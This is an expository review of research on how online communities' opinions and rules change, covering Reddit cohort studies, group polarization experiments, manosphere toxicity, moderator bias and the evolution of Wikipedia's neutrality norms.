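Kim, Veselovsky and Anderson (2023) analysed the comments themselves in *Capturing Dynamics in Online Public Discourse* and came to a different conclusion. They collected 1.22 million Reddit comments by about 340,000 users on universal basic income, a regular, unconditional payment to every citizen. They scored each comment 1 if it supported the idea, 0 if it was neutral and −1 if it opposed it. Supporters outnumbered opponents throughout, but the average score fell from mid-2016 until early 2019 and then regained most of that loss by 2022.

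Kim and colleagues divided the authors into cohorts by the year of their first comment anywhere on Reddit. The average stance at time t is then

S(t) = p_1(t) s_1(t) + p_2(t) s_2(t) + …

where p is each cohort's share of the comments and s its average stance. The same fall in S can come about in very different ways. If two cohorts with stances of 0.4 and 0.2 write half the comments each, the average is 0.3. It drops to 0.25 if both cohorts cool by 0.05, or if neither changes and the less enthusiastic one comes to write three quarters of the comments.

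To see which had happened, the researchers recalculated S(t) twice. When they let the stances vary and fixed the shares at their long-run averages, the result had a correlation of 0.994 with the real history. When they fixed the stances and let the shares vary, the correlation was 0.79 and the total error was almost ten times as large. They got a similar result when they grouped comments by the partisan leaning of the subreddit, using Waller and Anderson's scores. Changing stances within the groups gave a correlation of 0.97, and changes in where people talked gave 0.46.

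So opinion shifted within cohorts and communities far more than the mix of cohorts and communities changed. This doesn't establish that individuals changed their minds, because the members of the 2014 cohort who discussed basic income in 2016 may not be the ones who discussed it in 2020. Andrew Yang ran for US president on a promise of basic income, and his campaign's subreddit is among the ten with the most comments in the data. If the campaign drew long-standing Reddit users who already liked the idea into the discussion, every cohort would have become more favourable without anyone changing their mind. Waller and Anderson date users from their first political comment, so they would have classed some of these people as new, which may explain part of the difference between the two studies.

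The scoring is also rough. A language model labelled 10,000 comments, and the researchers trained a smaller model on those labels to score the rest. On a sample of 95 comments, the smaller model's labels matched a human reader's 61% of the time. Most of its errors involved neutral comments, and it confused support with opposition only six times.

### Following the same people

Settling this question requires following individual users over time. Rizoiu and colleagues did this on r/Brexit for 27 periods between 2015 and 2021, and found that fewer than 1% of users kept posting through three or more periods in a row.

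In Rizoiu and colleagues' study, more active users were much more likely to return. Those who returned had averaged 18.5 comments in a period, against 3.8 for those who left. The extremity of users' opinions made almost no difference once the researchers allowed for how much people posted and how many others they talked to. The people who left had more extreme scores than those who stayed, but much of that difference arose because a user who posts a single partisan comment gets the most extreme score possible, and people who post once seldom return. About half of the people who had interacted with one of the most prolific users returned, compared with a third of the rest, so a small core of prolific users may influence who stays as well as what they read.

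In the example forum, departures caused most of the shift because endorsers were more likely to leave. The r/Brexit data show little sign of such selective departure, but the users who remained were still unrepresentative. They took a side more often than users in general but held it less strongly.

Members who stayed changed little. A user's current position was the best predictor of their next one, far better than any feature of the discussions they joined. Some of this stability may be artificial, because a user who writes only neutral comments looks stable whatever they think. In 58% of cases, a user's score for a period was exactly zero, usually because all their comments were neutral.

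Evidence from outside forums is similar. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) followed people's conversations with AI chatbots and found that individuals usually changed their habits much less than the whole population of users appeared to. *Tracking Patterns in Toxicity and Antisocial Behavior Over User Lifetimes* (2024) cites earlier work which found that users whom a community eventually banned differed from other users from their first post, though their behaviour also changed over time.

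These studies track people's views for months or a few years, mostly on subjects they had probably made up their minds about before joining. They are weaker evidence about norms that members first encounter in a community, such as how to cite a source or treat a newcomer.

### Members who stop adapting

Language is one such norm, and changes in it are easy to date. In 2013 Cristian Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and four co-authors published *No Country for Old Members*, a study of two beer-review sites that had each run for more than ten years and had several thousand contributors. They tracked when each site adopted new expressions and compared every member's posts, from first to last, with the site's language at the time.

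*The speaker shapes the language and the language shapes the speaker*, a linguist's account of the study, describes how reviewers referred to a beer's smell. Some wrote "aroma" and others just "S". New members' usage at first differed from whatever was current. They then learned the current usage, and for a while they were quick to adopt other people's new expressions and coin their own. About a third of the way through their time on the site, they stopped doing this and kept the expressions of their own generation while the site's language continued to change.

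Members who stayed for one year and members who stayed for ten followed the same pattern. The survey *Computational Sociolinguistics* (2015) reports that the point at which people stopped adapting depended on how long they would eventually stay. This makes it hard to say what caused what. Long membership may make people set in their ways, or people who are losing interest may stop keeping up and then leave. Nemo (2013), writing on a mailing list for Wikipedia researchers, favoured using the second explanation to find wiki editors who were likely to quit, by looking for those whose language had stopped changing.

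If people do stop adapting, later changes in a community's conventions have to come mainly from newer members, and the oldest members' disapproval is weak evidence about whether a change was good. That weakens the endorsement test. The "one third" figure doesn't carry over to a deliberation that nobody leaves, because it is a fraction of a member's total time in the community. Choosing "S" over "aroma" also involves no significant reasons, and people may well remain open to a good argument long after they stop picking up slang.

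Newcomers sometimes leave before they can change a forum's views. *Effects of Algorithmic Visibility on Conspiracy Communities* (2025) studied r/conspiracy after the financier Jeffrey Epstein died in jail in 2019, when the subreddit suddenly became visible to a mainstream audience. People who joined in that surge left much sooner than those who had joined after Epstein's arrest a few weeks earlier. A shift caused by such newcomers might disappear when they leave. But in a model described in *Dynamics of collective minds in online communities* (2025), a period of high turnover made a community forget its past faster, and the effect on which ideas it associated with each other lasted after turnover returned to normal. The model shows only that a lasting effect is possible. Reddit's 2016 cohort, which stayed more polarized than earlier users, is better evidence that it happens.

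### Reading values from text

None of the studies so far measures values directly. A person can turn against basic income because they come to believe it would raise prices, which is a change in factual belief, or because they decide that nobody deserves money for nothing, which is a change in values. Their comments would look much the same in either case.

In *Investigating Human Values in Online Communities*, Borenstein, Arora and colleagues (2024) tried to infer values from posts, using the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's list of ten basic human values: power, achievement, hedonism, stimulation, self-direction, universalism, benevolence, tradition, conformity and security. Universalism means concern for the welfare of all people and of nature, while benevolence means concern for the people one deals with often.

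The researchers trained one model to detect whether a text is about a given value, and another to classify the text as for or against it. They ran both models on posts and comments from 11,616 subreddits from January to August 2022, with at most 1,000 texts from each subreddit. A subreddit's score for a value is the average over its texts. By this measure, r/vegan is strongly against conformity, and subreddits that share many users tend to have similar values.

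These measurements contain errors from several sources. Human readers only partly agree about what a text expresses. When three people ranked texts by how closely they related to a value, their rankings had an average correlation of 0.63 with one another, and the model's ranking had a correlation of 0.51 with theirs. The model was better at identifying the clearest cases. Two readers judging whether a text was for or against a value agreed only moderately before discussing their judgments. The models were also trained on other kinds of text, including formal arguments, which contain less sarcasm than Reddit does. They classified r/monarchism as against tradition, which may be an error of this kind.

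Borenstein and colleagues also compared their scores with surveys. Tradition came up more in the subreddits of US states that were more conservative (correlation 0.55) and more religious (0.63). Across 32 countries, however, the correlation between values on Reddit and values in questionnaires averaged −0.03, or essentially zero. Reddit users are not typical of their countries, and people write differently for an audience, so a community's posts are poor evidence of what its members would say in private. The researchers also left out texts with fewer than ten upvotes, so the texts they analyzed are ones each community rewarded and may reflect its norms more than its members' own values.

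The study covers eight months, so it doesn't measure change. Repeating it every year would be difficult because a community's vocabulary also changes, and a model trained on old phrases may misclassify new wording as new values. The choice of words to count can also reverse a finding. Xu examined how often Reddit posts about climate action also contained language associated with a backlash. After countries adopted the Paris Agreement in 2015, this link strengthened by 9.3 percentage points when measured with a broad list of backlash words, but weakened by 0.4 points with a narrow list of explicit phrases.

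Random errors also distort the split between changes of mind and turnover, because they make the group's shift look smaller than it was and individuals look more changeable than they are. Suppose a classifier judges 80% of people correctly, whichever view they hold. The example forum's fall from 40% to 26% would look like a fall from 44% to about 36%. If the errors at the two dates were independent, 32% of the people who never changed their mind would also seem to have switched sides, because the classifier would be right about them once and wrong once. Averaging many posts by the same person reduces the problem, but the few people who post that much are unlike the rest.

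## When do like-minded communities grow more extreme?

Users who stayed in r/Brexit hardly changed their positions from one period to the next. In experiments, however, opinions often shift within a couple of hours when everyone in the discussion already leans the same way, usually further in that direction. Psychologists have studied this tendency, called group polarization, since the late 1960s.

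### Experiments with like-minded groups

*What Happened on Deliberation Day?* (Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie, 2007) reports an experiment in which 63 Colorado citizens met in groups to discuss global warming, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples. Some groups came from Boulder, a mostly liberal city, and others from Colorado Springs, a mostly conservative one. After talking, the liberals became more liberal on all three issues and the conservatives became more conservative. Deliberation failed the convergence test in this small experiment, because the two cities moved apart. On any one issue, at most one of them can have been moving toward the right answer.

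The averaging models don't explain well why like-minded communities grow more extreme. An average never falls outside the range of the opinions that go into it, so a group in the DeGroot model can become more extreme on average only if its more extreme members have more influence than the rest.

Psychologists have two main explanations, which Lindell, Strandberg and colleagues (2018) set out in *Samtal om svenskan* ("Conversations about Swedish"). One is that the group hears a lopsided pool of arguments. Suppose each of six members knows three arguments for a stricter rule and one against, all different. Once they have shared them, everyone has heard 18 arguments for the rule and 6 against. The proportions haven't changed, but each member's surplus of arguments for the rule has grown from two to twelve, so they will probably feel much surer. People also tend to believe arguments that support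 their views more readily than arguments against them.

A group's pool of arguments can be lopsided even if its members don't share a political outlook. Schkade, Sunstein and Kahneman (2000), in *Deliberating About Dollars*, studied more than 500 mock juries with over 3,000 members. The juries' awards were systematically higher than the median of what their members had favoured before deliberating. They attributed this to a "rhetorical asymmetry", meaning that arguments for higher awards had the advantage in discussion.

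The other explanation is social comparison, which can make a group more extreme even if nobody hears a new argument. Members want the group's approval, and they notice that it goes to people who hold the shared view a little more strongly than average. So they move that way themselves, which raises the average, and the next person has to hold the view more strongly still to win the same approval.

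The two explanations have different implications for the reasons test. A group that moved because it heard mostly one side was at least responding to reasons, and it might move back if it heard the arguments it missed. If members moved to win approval, hearing those arguments would probably have much less effect. Both processes are likely to occur in a real forum, and they would produce similar posts.

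Like-minded discussion can also change what people think is permissible. *Accepting Violence* reports a laboratory experiment with 188 participants in which talking with people who shared their views made politically aggrieved participants more willing to accept political violence. It also made opinions within the groups less diverse.

But like-minded groups don't always become more extreme. *Deliberation in group decisions* used a version of the dictator game, in which one side decides how to divide some money and the other has no say. Discussion made choices more moderate in every condition, and even groups made up only of selfish people behaved less selfishly than their members did alone. Perhaps this is because it is hard to argue aloud for keeping all the money. If so, the mock juries and the selfish groups both moved toward whatever was easier to defend in front of other people.

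### What moderators and balanced briefings change

Deliberative Polling, a form of discussion designed by the political scientist James Fishkin, is meant to counter both causes of group polarization. *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) describes its use in "America in One Room", which brought a national stratified random sample of 526 registered voters to Dallas for a long weekend in September 2019. A control group of 844 answered the same questions but stayed at home.

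The organisers randomly assigned participants to groups of about 13. Each group discussed immigration, the economy, health care, the environment and foreign policy, using briefings that experts with opposing views had checked. Trained moderators made sure arguments on both sides came up and gave no hint of their own opinions. The groups also agreed on questions for panels of experts who disagreed. The organisers intended these arrangements to balance the pool of arguments. To limit social comparison, the groups took no votes, and participants gave their final opinions in a confidential questionnaire.

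Participants rated 47 proposals from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly favour). Fishkin and colleagues called 26 proposals extremely polarized because most Democrats and most Republicans with an opinion took opposite sides, and at least 15% of each party chose 0 or 10. The parties' average ratings moved closer together on 22 of the 26. On 20, they moved closer by significantly more than in the control group. Those 20 include one proposal on which the parties ended up on the same side. The table gives average ratings for four of the proposals.

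| Proposal | Democrats, before and after | Republicans, before and after | Gap, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admit fewer refugees | 3.30, 2.39 | 7.05, 4.72 | 3.75, 2.33 |
| Keep protections for people brought to the US illegally as children | 8.74, 9.25 | 4.64, 6.11 | 4.10, 3.14 |
| Raise the minimum wage to $15 | 8.31, 6.34 | 3.26, 2.57 | 5.05, 3.77 |
| Give every newborn a government-funded bond | 6.82, 3.51 | 2.68, 1.35 | 4.14, 2.16 |

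The gap between the parties sometimes narrowed without both becoming more moderate. On refugees, Democrats moved further toward their own end of the scale, but Republicans moved much more in the same direction. Both parties turned against the newborn bond. The gap grew on a few proposals, such as a Green New Deal. Of the 21 proposals that were less polarized to begin with, the parties moved significantly closer on only five.

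People who had started at 0 or 10 moved toward the middle on all 26 polarized proposals. They had no room to move outward, but they moved significantly more than people in the control group who had started at the same extremes. Participants also felt warmer toward the other party. On a scale from 0 to 100, Democrats' average rating of Republicans rose from 19 to 33 and Republicans' rating of Democrats from 20 to 35, while the control group's ratings barely changed.

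Averages don't show how individual members' opinions changed. *Beyond Polarization* (2026) points out that opinions can converge in very different ways and still produce the same final distribution. Everyone may move the same fraction of the way toward the average, so that the most conservative member is still the most conservative, or people may change places. Changing places suggests that individuals reconsidered their views rather than all compromising a little.

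Most of the changes in policy opinion didn't last. Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues (2024), in *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?*, surveyed the same people again in July 2020. On a scale from 0 (most liberal) to 10 (most conservative), the average position on immigration had moved from 4.34 to 3.17 over the weekend and was back up to 4.01 by July. Across all the polarized issues, the long-term effect seemed to disappear once Fishkin and colleagues allowed for changes in the control group. Participation had a more lasting effect on political engagement and on how people voted. Fishkin and colleagues expected opinions to revert, because people had gone back to their usual friends and news sources during a bitter election campaign. This suggests that the conditions have to continue for their effects to last, though a single weekend is weak evidence about what years of such discussion would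 do.

Unlike the Colorado groups, the Dallas groups had members who disagreed with one another, as well as moderators and briefings, so comparing the two experiments can't show which difference mattered. A Finnish experiment separates these differences better. Strandberg, Himmelroos and Grönlund (2019), in *Do discussions in like-minded groups necessarily lead to more extreme opinions?*, kept the groups like-minded and varied only how they talked. Free discussion made opinions more extreme, but discussion with rules did not.

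Lindell and colleagues describe 187 participants in this experiment. All were Finnish speakers, and they discussed the status of Swedish, Finland's other national language. The researchers scored people from 0 to 14 on how favourable they were to Swedish, left out those in the middle, and grouped the rest with others on the same side. Within each side, they randomly assigned people to one of two kinds of two-hour discussion. In one, a moderator enforced five rules: let everyone take part equally, accept that no opinion is right or wrong and nobody has the final truth, give reasons, be respectful and open-minded, and try to see things from other people's positions. The other had no rules, and the moderator only watched.

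Without rules, scores rose from 10.18 to 10.55 among supporters of Swedish and fell from 4.15 to 3.90 among opponents, so both camps became more extreme. With rules, supporters' scores barely changed and opponents' scores rose to 4.47, a more moderate position. Across both camps, opinions became more extreme by 0.31 points without rules and less extreme by 0.16 points with them.

These effects are small on a 14-point scale, and the outward shift among opponents could easily have been chance. The experiment also can't separate the effect of the rules from that of the moderator. The rule that no opinion is right or wrong may have pushed people toward the middle whatever the arguments were. If so, the result shows that instructions can restrain a group, not that the group reasoned better. Lindell and colleagues add that real like-minded communities take much longer to form and may be harder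 to shift.

Every Finnish group, moderated or not, received the same neutral information, so the information alone didn't prevent polarization. Fishkin and colleagues likewise cite earlier Deliberative Polls in which people who only received information changed their opinions little or not at all. How people discussed the information seems to have mattered more.

Both sets of organisers let participants reach their own conclusions but guided almost everything else. Outsiders picked the participants, set the agenda, supplied the facts and provided a neutral chair. In a typical subreddit, people join because the subject or the outlook appeals to them, members supply the arguments, and the moderators are members with views of their own. Upvotes also publicly show the group's approval of each comment, which creates the kind of social pressure that the Dallas organisers tried to remove. An unguided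 community can adopt rules like the Finnish ones, but its members have to want them and keep enforcing them.

### Fourteen years of the manosphere

The best-documented long case of a set of communities becoming more extreme is the "manosphere", a loose network of websites about men's grievances. Horta Ribeiro, Blackburn and colleagues (2020), in *The Evolution of the Manosphere Across the Web*, collected 28.8 million posts from 51 subreddits and six independent forums, going back to 2005. They sorted the subreddits into five groups:

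- Men's rights activists campaign on issues such as divorce and custody law, which they think discriminate against men.
- Pickup artists trade techniques for seducing women.
- r/TheRedPill and related subreddits mix ideas from the other groups, especially pickup advice.
- Men Going Their Own Way, or MGTOW, believe that society is rigged against men beyond repair and that men should give up on women.
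- Incels, short for "involuntary celibates", are mostly young men who share a strong sense of rejection and rage toward women. Members often express a wish to hurt others or themselves.

Until 2011, the first two groups dominated. From 2012 to 2016, r/TheRedPill and MGTOW grew while pickup artists declined. From 2016 to 2018, incels and MGTOW became the most prominent.

Horta Ribeiro and colleagues measured how hostile the posts were using Perspective, a Google program that scores text from 0 to 1 for "severe toxicity", meaning language so hateful or aggressive that it is likely to make people leave a discussion. They also counted words from a list of misogynistic terms. On the two measures together, incels, MGTOW and r/TheRedPill scored highest, men's rights activists came in the middle and pickup artists lowest. Posts by incels and MGTOW also became more toxic over time, and by 2019 they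 were about as toxic as posts on Gab, a social network with many far-right users.

The researchers then looked for people who had posted in one group of subreddits one year and in another the next. Among those who commented in MGTOW subreddits in 2012, more than 30% had commented in men's rights subreddits in 2011. About 10% of the people on r/TheRedPill and related subreddits in 2012 had posted in pickup subreddits the year before. But not all the movement was toward more extreme groups. In one early year, 13% of incel posters went on to post in pickup subreddits. Many people also posted in several groups at once, so someone counted as migrating may not have left the old group.

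Sorting and new arrivals explain a good deal of the manosphere's growing toxicity. The older communities mostly did not turn into the newer ones. After 2013, the number of active accounts in men's rights subreddits stayed fairly steady, as did the number of posts in pickup subreddits, while the newer groups outgrew them. The manosphere could therefore become more toxic even if nobody in the older groups changed. Incels, who became the largest group by activity, had the least overlap with the others in their early years. About 5% of those posting in incel subreddits in 2013 had come from pickup subreddits, compared with the roughly 2% the researchers would expect from random Reddit users. Most incels had probably never belonged to a milder group on Reddit.

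The evidence that individuals changed is weaker. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues describe the movement between groups as a possible "radicalization pathway", but they didn't compare the same person's posts before and after a move. A man who left men's rights for MGTOW in 2012 may have become more extreme through years of discussion, or he may have already held those views and found a place that suited them. The researchers raise a similar question about later moves from MGTOW to incel subreddits, asking whether the users were changing their minds.

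The way the groups split shows signs of both processes. Men's rights activists and MGTOW agree that society is unfair to men, but the activists want to reform it, while MGTOW think reform is hopeless. *Jointly modelling the evolution of social structure and language in online communities* (2024) describes MGTOW criticising the activists' efforts, and incels despising pickup artists for trying to attract women at all. Each split leaves a group whose members agree with one another more than before. According to the experiments, that agreement makes a further shift more likely, so sorting may make individuals more likely to change.

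At least one forum changed without splitting off. A well-known pickup artist founded Rooshv as a place to discuss seduction and sex tourism. It gradually filled with anti-feminist and far-right material, and in 2019 its founder condemned sex outside marriage as sinful. This change in values nearly reversed the forum's original purpose, so "more extreme" is too simple a description of some changes. It is hard to tell how much of the change came from argument among members, from the founder's own conversion, or from new members.

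Moderation also mattered. Reddit banned r/Incels in November 2017, and within hours its users had their own forum, Incels.is. Average toxicity was about 0.2 in the incel subreddits at the time of the ban and about 0.3 on the new forum, roughly the difference between Gab and the even more hostile 4chan. Users probably felt free to write what Reddit's moderators would have removed, or the angriest members were the ones who moved, since people can't have changed their values that much in a few hours. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues warn that differences in post length could also explain some of the gap.

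The researchers picked these communities because they belonged to a movement already known for misogyny and harassment, so their history shows that a network can grow more extreme but not how often this happens.

### When moderators remove the other side

A forum that starts with mixed views can end up with mostly one side's arguments if its moderators remove the other side's comments. The University of Michigan's *U-M study explores how political bias in content moderation on social media* describes how Justin Huang, Jangwon Choi and Yuqin Wan studied removals in more than a hundred subreddits. They analysed over 600 million comments, according to Dataconomy (2024), and found that moderators were significantly more likely to remove comments that went against their own politics. On a scale from 0 (staunch Republican) to 100 (staunch Democrat), the average user scored 58 and the average moderator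 62. So moderators as a group were politically similar to users, and the effect on any one subreddit depends on who moderates it.

People who argue against a forum's majority may also be ruder than the rest, which would give even a fair moderator more to remove. Nautilus' *The Anonymous Culture Cops of the Internet* reports an experiment that helps separate bias from rudeness, because the comments came in crude and polite versions. Participants decided which comments to delete. Those who strongly identified with their political cause deleted almost 30% of the comments they disagreed with and about 16% of those they agreed with more. Other participants deleted about 20% of both. If people strongly attached to a cause are also more likely to volunteer as moderators, which seems plausible, forums will tend to give the job to those most likely to be biased.

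Biased content removal can affect both mechanisms of group polarization. Readers see fewer opposing arguments, and they come to think that fewer members hold opposing views. Both effects can occur without anyone leaving, so a study of turnover alone could miss them.

### Evidence against the echo chamber

Large political forums are often much less like-minded than the manosphere. *No Echo in the Chambers of Political Interactions on Reddit* (De Francisci Morales, Monti and Starnini, 2021) found that supporters of Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump on r/politics in 2016 tended to reply to the other side more than to their own. Luan and colleagues' later data from the same subreddit showed a modest tendency the other way, so the result seems to depend on the period or on how researchers measure opinion. People in both studies did reply to those who disagreed with them, though some of the replies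 were surely hostile.

Polarization on Reddit also seems to be concentrated in a few communities. *Echo Tunnels* examined the news that users shared across the whole site. Reddit looked polarized overall, especially on the right, but most of the polarization came from small, highly partisan communities that accounted for a minority of the news shared. In those communities, it began well before the 2016 shift that Waller and Anderson measured, and it persisted through Reddit's largest round of moderation. The manosphere fits this pattern fairly well. A site can contain communities that grow steadily more extreme while most of its users belong to none of them.

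Avalle, Di Marco and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent interaction patterns across social media platforms and over time*, compared conversations on eight platforms over 34 years, beginning with Usenet, a network of discussion groups older than the web. They found much the same patterns across platforms, topics and decades. Longer conversations were more toxic, but toxicity didn't necessarily rise as a discussion went on, and it didn't always drive people away. This is good evidence against the idea that online discussion inevitably becomes nastier with time, or that recent platforms created the problem.

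Toxicity scores are much weaker evidence about whether opinions become more extreme, because they measure how people write. Someone who calmly argues that women should not vote can score low, while two people with moderate views on tax can score high if they lose their tempers. The manosphere data include some mismatches of this kind. r/TheRedPill was about as toxic as MGTOW but used misogynistic terms only about as often as the milder men's rights activists. Rooshv scored no higher for such terms than comparable subreddits, though by 2012 the Southern Poverty Law Center, an American group that monitors extremism, had listed it as notoriously misogynistic.

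Avalle and colleagues suggest that conversations become more hostile partly because participants disagree. If a forum drives out dissenters, its remaining members have fewer people to argue with, so they may well become more polite as their views become more extreme.

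## How are a community's rules set, and how do they change later?

Researchers gave the Finnish discussion groups five rules, but online communities have to find their own. Most founders don't begin by working out what their members need. *The Relational Origins of Rules in Online Communities* (Kiene, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with 40 leaders of 34 communities. These were subreddits, servers in the Fediverse (a network of independent social media sites that exchange posts), and wikis about films, games and comics on a site called Fandom. Most of the leaders had looked at other communities and started from their rules, and few had thought up a set themselves.

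In the Fediverse, people who run servers copied each other's rules partly for the sake of reputation. They can block any other server, so they read each other's rules for signs that somebody is moderating. Many copied the rules of mastodon.social, the largest server, and some never changed them. Subreddits and fan wikis can't block one another, and their leaders more often altered borrowed rules to set their community apart from its neighbours. One person who ran two question-and-answer subreddits kept the rules strict in one and loose in the other so that newcomers could see the difference.

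This copying makes the convergence test harder to apply. In *Rules and Rule-Making in the Five Largest Wikipedias*, Hwang and Shaw (2022) found that the Japanese edition created 29 rule pages, a quarter of its total, in its first year, and that at least 16 of them began as translations from English. Of the 780 rule pages in the five editions, 221 have a counterpart in all five and 259 exist in only one. The shared rules are mostly the older ones, so much of the agreement between editions may come from copying English Wikipedia.

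Later rule changes often followed growth or decline. On a server for musicians in one city, promoters began to crowd out conversation, so its leader restricted self-promotion. When a television series ended and its subreddit emptied, the moderators discussed allowing fan fiction and memes to keep people posting. Fediverse leaders, who pay for their own servers, mostly decided on changes alone, while small groups made the decisions on fan wikis and some subreddits polled their members. These accounts are leaders' recollections, and ordinary members might describe the changes differently.

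### Why early rules keep their lead

English Wikipedia had no older edition to copy, so its editors wrote their own rules. Heaberlin and DeDeo (2016), in *The Evolution of Wikipedia's Norm Network*, mapped these rules by starting from the page "Assume good faith" and following the links. They found 1,976 pages that set out, explain or comment on norms, joined by 17,235 links. Only 169 of the pages were official policies or guidelines. Most of the others were essays, in which editors give advice or opinions.

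Centrality here measures a page's importance. It is the share of time a reader would spend on the page if they followed links at random and, 15% of the time, jumped to a random page instead. This is nearly the same calculation as the one for influence in a DeGroot group.

Wikipedia's editors had written over half of its policy and guideline pages by May 2005, before the number of active editors reached 20% of its peak. By the peak, in March 2007, they had written over 80%. Fewer than a third of the unofficial pages, such as essays, existed by then. Of the 20 most central pages in 2015, 11 dated from before 2004, when Wikipedia had less than 3% of its peak number of editors. The most central page, "Neutral point of view", dates from December 2001.

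The ranking also hardly changed. Pages' centrality in 2001 correlated at 0.87 with their centrality in 2015. That figure covers only pages that existed in 2001, and Heaberlin and DeDeo mapped only pages that still existed in 2015, so rules that editors had deleted are missing. Still, no page written after 2006 reached the top 20.

Early pages keep their lead because people tend to link to pages that already have many links. Someone writing a new essay on propaganda will link to the well-known neutrality page, and probably not to last month's essay on a similar theme. The number of links grew by about 12.7% a year on average among pages with fewer than 100 incoming links, and by about 10.6% among those with fewer than ten. At those rates, a page with 50 links has about 91 after five years and a page with 5 has about 8, so the gap between them grows from 45 links to 83.

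The pages that lasted were both early and popular with editors. Many old pages stayed obscure, and once Heaberlin and DeDeo controlled for how many people had edited a page, its age predicted almost nothing.

The early rules may have survived because they were good, or because people who disliked them never joined or found it easier to reinterpret a famous page than to replace it. Heaberlin and DeDeo raise all of these possibilities, but a map of links can't distinguish between them. They also point out that a small founding group can write rules that suit its own circumstances. If the first editors were mostly students with flexible hours, for example, they might have come to rely on everyone answering criticism in short, rapid bursts. Later editors with less flexible hours would then lose arguments for reasons unrelated to the merits of what they argued.

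As the network grew, the leading norms drew apart from one another. To measure this, Heaberlin and DeDeo ran the random reader backwards for five steps, from a page to the pages that link to it. The reader ends up among pages that depend on the starting page for context. If p_i and q_i are the chances of ending at page i from two different starting pages, the overlap between those two is

O = Σ p_i q_i / √(Σ p_i² × Σ q_i²)

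Suppose a reader who starts at the neutrality page is equally likely to end at page A or page B, and one who starts at the civility page is equally likely to end at page B or page C. The overlap between the two readers' chances of ending at each page is 0.5. It would be 1 if those chances were identical and 0 if the readers could never end at the same page. Among the leading norms, the average overlap fell quickly as editors added pages and levelled off only in 2008.

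Editors thus wrote separate commentary on each principle, and few pages dealt with conflicts between principles. The essay "Civil POV pushing" is an exception, describing editors who slant articles while staying carefully polite. With few pages like it, editors can endorse both neutrality and civility for years without settling which should take priority when they conflict.

### The headings stay and the meaning moves

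In *The Evolution and Consequences of Peer Producing Wikipedia's Rules*, Keegan and Fiesler (2017) examined 725,000 revisions to 2,012 pages of rules and discussions of rules. They found that editors were still making and debating rules more than ten years after Wikipedia began, but that the older rules got more attention, editors had become less able to change them, and activity was shifting from revision to discussion.

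The two studies are compatible because they measured different things. Heaberlin and DeDeo counted links to a page, which stay the same when editors rewrite the page or start to read it differently. The neutrality page could therefore keep its rank even if it came to mean nearly the opposite of what it meant in 2001. Most of the work on rules now consists of arguing about what they mean. Hwang and Shaw counted about 266,000 edits to English Wikipedia's rule pages by the end of 2020, and about 1.09 million to their talk pages.

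Editors often made a rule official before they agreed on its content. A rule becomes official when someone adds a banner to its page declaring it a policy or guideline. In *Templates and sovereignty*, Jankowski, Celis Bueno and colleagues (2026) studied how this happened for 15 rules in five language editions. Only 32 people in total took part in making ten of those rules official, mostly by editing the page. The people who added the banners did not have to show consensus, but anyone who now wants to change such a rule is supposed to.

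English Wikipedia's guideline on reliable sources was much harder to establish. Editors argued for months over whether it was a guideline at all, and a survey of 40 people didn't settle the matter. The dispute ended soon after Jimmy Wales, Wikipedia's co-founder, changed the banner himself. Jankowski and colleagues cite earlier work that found the guideline's text changed most between 2011 and 2020, well after the dispute ended.

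Changing the principles themselves has not become easier. *We need to innovate with Wikimedia decision-making* (Lodewijk, 2026) is by a researcher on deliberative democracy who has edited Dutch Wikipedia since 2005. In Lodewijk's experience, editors can usually add a rule for a new problem but hardly ever agree to rethink an old one. Lodewijk also says that 150 participants is a good turnout for a policy discussion on English Wikipedia. This is one editor's opinion, but a veteran who commented on it had noticed something similar. The veteran wrote that often only a few people are left to decide by the time a discussion ends, because the others have given up out of frustration or boredom.

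### How one side of an argument left Wikipedia

*Rule Ambiguity, Institutional Clashes, and Population Loss* (Steinsson, 2023) is the most detailed study of a Wikipedia rule whose meaning changed. The rule, neutrality, requires editors to represent fairly and "proportionately" all the significant views that reliable sources have published. The wording leaves open which views are significant, which sources are reliable and what proportion is right.

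Steinsson took 63 articles on subjects that people had linked to pseudoscience, conspiracy theories or extremism, from homeopathy to climate change, and read the opening section of each as it stood at the end of every year from 2001 to 2020. Each version went into one of five categories:

1. Fringe normalization: the opening presents the fringe view without criticism.
2. Teach the controversy: it describes a live dispute, in which A says one thing and B another.
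3. False balance: it stresses the critics' expertise and evidence, but supporters get space to reply.
4. Identification of the fringe view: it makes clear that experts overwhelmingly reject the view, but supporters still get some space.
5. Proactive fringe-busting: it states the critics' position as fact and gives supporters no space.

Over the years, articles moved down this list, and none moved up. Newer articles tended to start near the bottom. In the early years, the homeopathy article reported what both advocates and critics said. By 2020, its first line called homeopathy "a pseudoscientific system of alternative medicine". The category names reflect one side's view. An editor who preferred the old approach might call the second category neutrality and the fifth bias, but would still see articles moving in the same direction.

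To explain it, Steinsson read the articles' talk pages, disciplinary records and individual editors' histories. Two camps, which Steinsson calls anti-fringe and pro-fringe, had read the neutrality rule differently from early on. The anti-fringe camp wanted articles to rely on strong sources and state those sources' conclusions as fact. The pro-fringe camp distrusted academics and leading newspapers, and wanted a wider range of sources, with every contested claim attributed to whoever made it.

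The anti-fringe camp won several early disputes. The Arbitration Committee, an elected panel that handles the worst conflicts, ruled on disputes about climate change in 2005 and pseudoscience in 2006. It punished editors for behaviour such as repeatedly undoing one another's edits, but most of those punished were prolific pro-fringe editors. Between 2005 and 2008, a fairly small group of experienced editors, many of them from the anti-fringe camp, wrote new guidelines on reliable sources, fringe theories and medical sources, which gave the camp rules to cite in later arguments.

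Winning one dispute made the next easier to win. Experienced editors know the procedures and are more likely to become administrators, so those who stayed gained influence. A larger group could also undo more changes. If each editor may undo a change three times before risking a penalty, three allies can undo nine changes while a lone opponent can undo three. And once editors had ranked some newspapers above others, they could cite the higher-ranked ones to decide what an article said.

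Some pro-fringe editors fought on, broke the rules and were banned. Others adapted and began to insist that criticism of left-wing politicians in *The New York Times* also be stated as plain fact, which strengthened the new reading of the rule. Many left or edited less. Steinsson checked what happened to the people who voted in a set of hotly contested decisions about neutrality, and found that pro-fringe voters, including many very active editors, had disappeared at a higher rate than other voters.

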